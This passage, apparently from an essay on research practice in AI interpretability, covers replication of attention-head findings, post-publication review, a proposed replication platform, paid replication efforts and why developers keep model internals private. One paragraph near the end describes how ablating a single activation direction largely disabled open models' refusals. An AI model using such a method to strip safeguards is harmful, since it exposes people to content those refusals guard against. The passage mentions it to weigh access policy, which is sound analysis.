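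Trott compared when and where attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token appeared in nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared at about the same point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the model were less consistent. Authors therefore have better support for claiming that similar models develop such heads early in training than for claiming that the heads are in a particular layer. The study ran on a 2022 Mac laptop. It measured only the heads' attention patterns, not their effect on the output.

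Other lists overlap with these. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for instance, includes stability across random seeds and paraphrases, as well as whether components are necessary, sufficient and specific. The overlap suggests some agreement about what good evidence looks like, but it doesn't mean that reviewers enforce any of the lists.

### Reviewing after publication

Much of the most useful criticism in this field appears after publication and outside journals, and it can be quick and expert. The critique of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the debate over its Golden Gate Bridge feature and several of the first tests of the Jacobian lens all appeared on an online forum. Lan and colleagues point out that such comments are hard to find because they are scattered across blogs, chat servers and social media, and that a site or user can delete them.

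One proposal is a shared platform where researchers would post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms of published work, and could revise them at any time. Users would also write guidelines there and keep updating them, as on Wikipedia. For example, someone might propose a test that every circuit paper should include, and others could post experiments for or against it.

The platform's third part would track what each claim depends on and warn people following the claim if an assumption turned out to be false. For example, after Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on random networks could get similar label scores, it could have flagged every claim that rested on a high average score. Lan and colleagues suggest that language models could trace these dependencies while people check the results.

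They use the dispute over group multiplication to argue for the platform. The platform could have displayed the two contradictory accounts side by side as soon as the second appeared, but reconciling them would still have required further research.

The platform would also need many active users, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge they don't have yet. They hope that public profiles would attract reviewers, as they attract contributors to the programming site Stack Overflow, and that researchers could eventually list their reviews and negative results on a CV. Listing them would help only if employers valued such work, which a platform can't guarantee.

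### Paying people to replicate

Replication takes time and usually earns little credit. One researcher who reimplemented earlier circuit experiments from scratch says the work was worthwhile mainly because it also contributed to a software library. *Position* (2026), a paper on explainability research in general, argues that reviewers should treat well-designed evaluations as contributions in their own right. Until reviewers do so, paying people to replicate results is the more direct solution.

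Second Look Research, which pays fellows to replicate work on AI safety, grew out of a complaint on the forum LessWrong. In *zroe1's Shortform*, zroe1 reported that a safety paper with over 100 karma (the site's voting score) was mostly false and got its good statistics from a very specific evaluation set-up. zroe1 declined to name the paper, so readers couldn't check the claim. zroe1 also estimated that a junior researcher could assess a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important safety papers for about $200,000 a year.

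One commenter offered $250 for a serious attempt to replicate the paper and another $250 if the attempt failed, so a failed replication would pay twice as much as a successful one. The team's founding document, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, warns against this kind of incentive because people who set out to find bad papers will find them. It also argues that bounties can't support larger replications, where computing alone may cost thousands of dollars.

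According to the document, the team implements each paper from scratch, then looks for missing baselines, undocumented limitations and results that hold for only one family of models. If something doesn't work, the team asks the authors for help, and it attaches their comment if they still disagree. It considers its own replications no more trustworthy than the original papers, and expects to find only minor problems in most papers.

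The team considers a paper's influence, how much other research depends on it, its recency, and the cost of replicating it. It also prioritizes papers that seem unlikely to replicate. That is a good use of limited money, but the team's failure rate will probably overstate the field's.

Sceptics on the forum asked for examples where an early replication would have saved a lot of research effort. They also suggested that influential results attract scrutiny anyway, and that AI companies may already replicate the methods they use. zroe1 replied that outsiders don't benefit from checks that companies keep private, and that waiting until a result is influential lets other research build on it before anyone has checked it.

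By early 2026 the team was recruiting fellows and a cofounder, according to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*. After its first summer, it estimated that rerunning a replicated study on a new model would usually cost at most $5,000. The fellows also found that writing up the results could take longer than the engineering, so the original estimate of 10 to 25 hours per paper was probably too low. Most of the studies on the team's rerun list concern what models write or how they behave, so paid replication seems to have done little so far to test claims about a model's internals.

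### Why authors and companies hold back

Strict requirements could discourage the loose exploration that a young field needs. Lan and colleagues think that informality was good for interpretability at first and that formal standards should remain minimal. Lin and Liu would apply their rules only to causal claims, so researchers could still publish an unexplained pattern as long as they called it unexplained. This seems a fair compromise, because it limits authors' claims but leaves them free to explore.

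Lan and colleagues argue that researchers who judge a method by its practical usefulness, rather than by whether its explanation is correct, still need to define "useful" and test for it. For instance, steering that works on one benchmark may fail in the situation where somebody wants to rely on it.

Checklists can also give false assurance. An author could copy "we assume that patching opens no unused path" into every paper without testing it. Readers would at least know what to test, but a regulator or busy reviewer might take the sentence as evidence that someone had already tested it. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from boilerplate, which requires the expertise that a checklist is supposed to replace.

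Developers have other reasons to keep a model's internals private. Weights are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors, and access to activations can be dangerous. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from the activations of open models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. A company that let anyone intervene on its best model would risk losing its refusals in the same way. This risk is a good reason not to give the public unrestricted access, but a weaker reason not to give a few evaluators supervised access.

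Public tools also need funding. Neuronpedia lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and others. Five of the nine releases it features most prominently come from Anthropic or its Fellows programme, and two come from Google DeepMind. This may just reflect how much these groups publish. The site also hosts a release from AxBench, the study in which simpler methods outperformed SAEs, so it doesn't exclude work that shows weaknesses in the methods it promotes.

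According to Decode Research's fundraising page, Neuronpedia's code and data have an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. If the site closed or removed a collection, somebody with a copy of the data could republish it, and an outsider could recompute any statistics that a funder had pressed the site to alter. The licence does not help if Neuronpedia never builds a tool or never features a release, and a rival site would have to fund its own servers.
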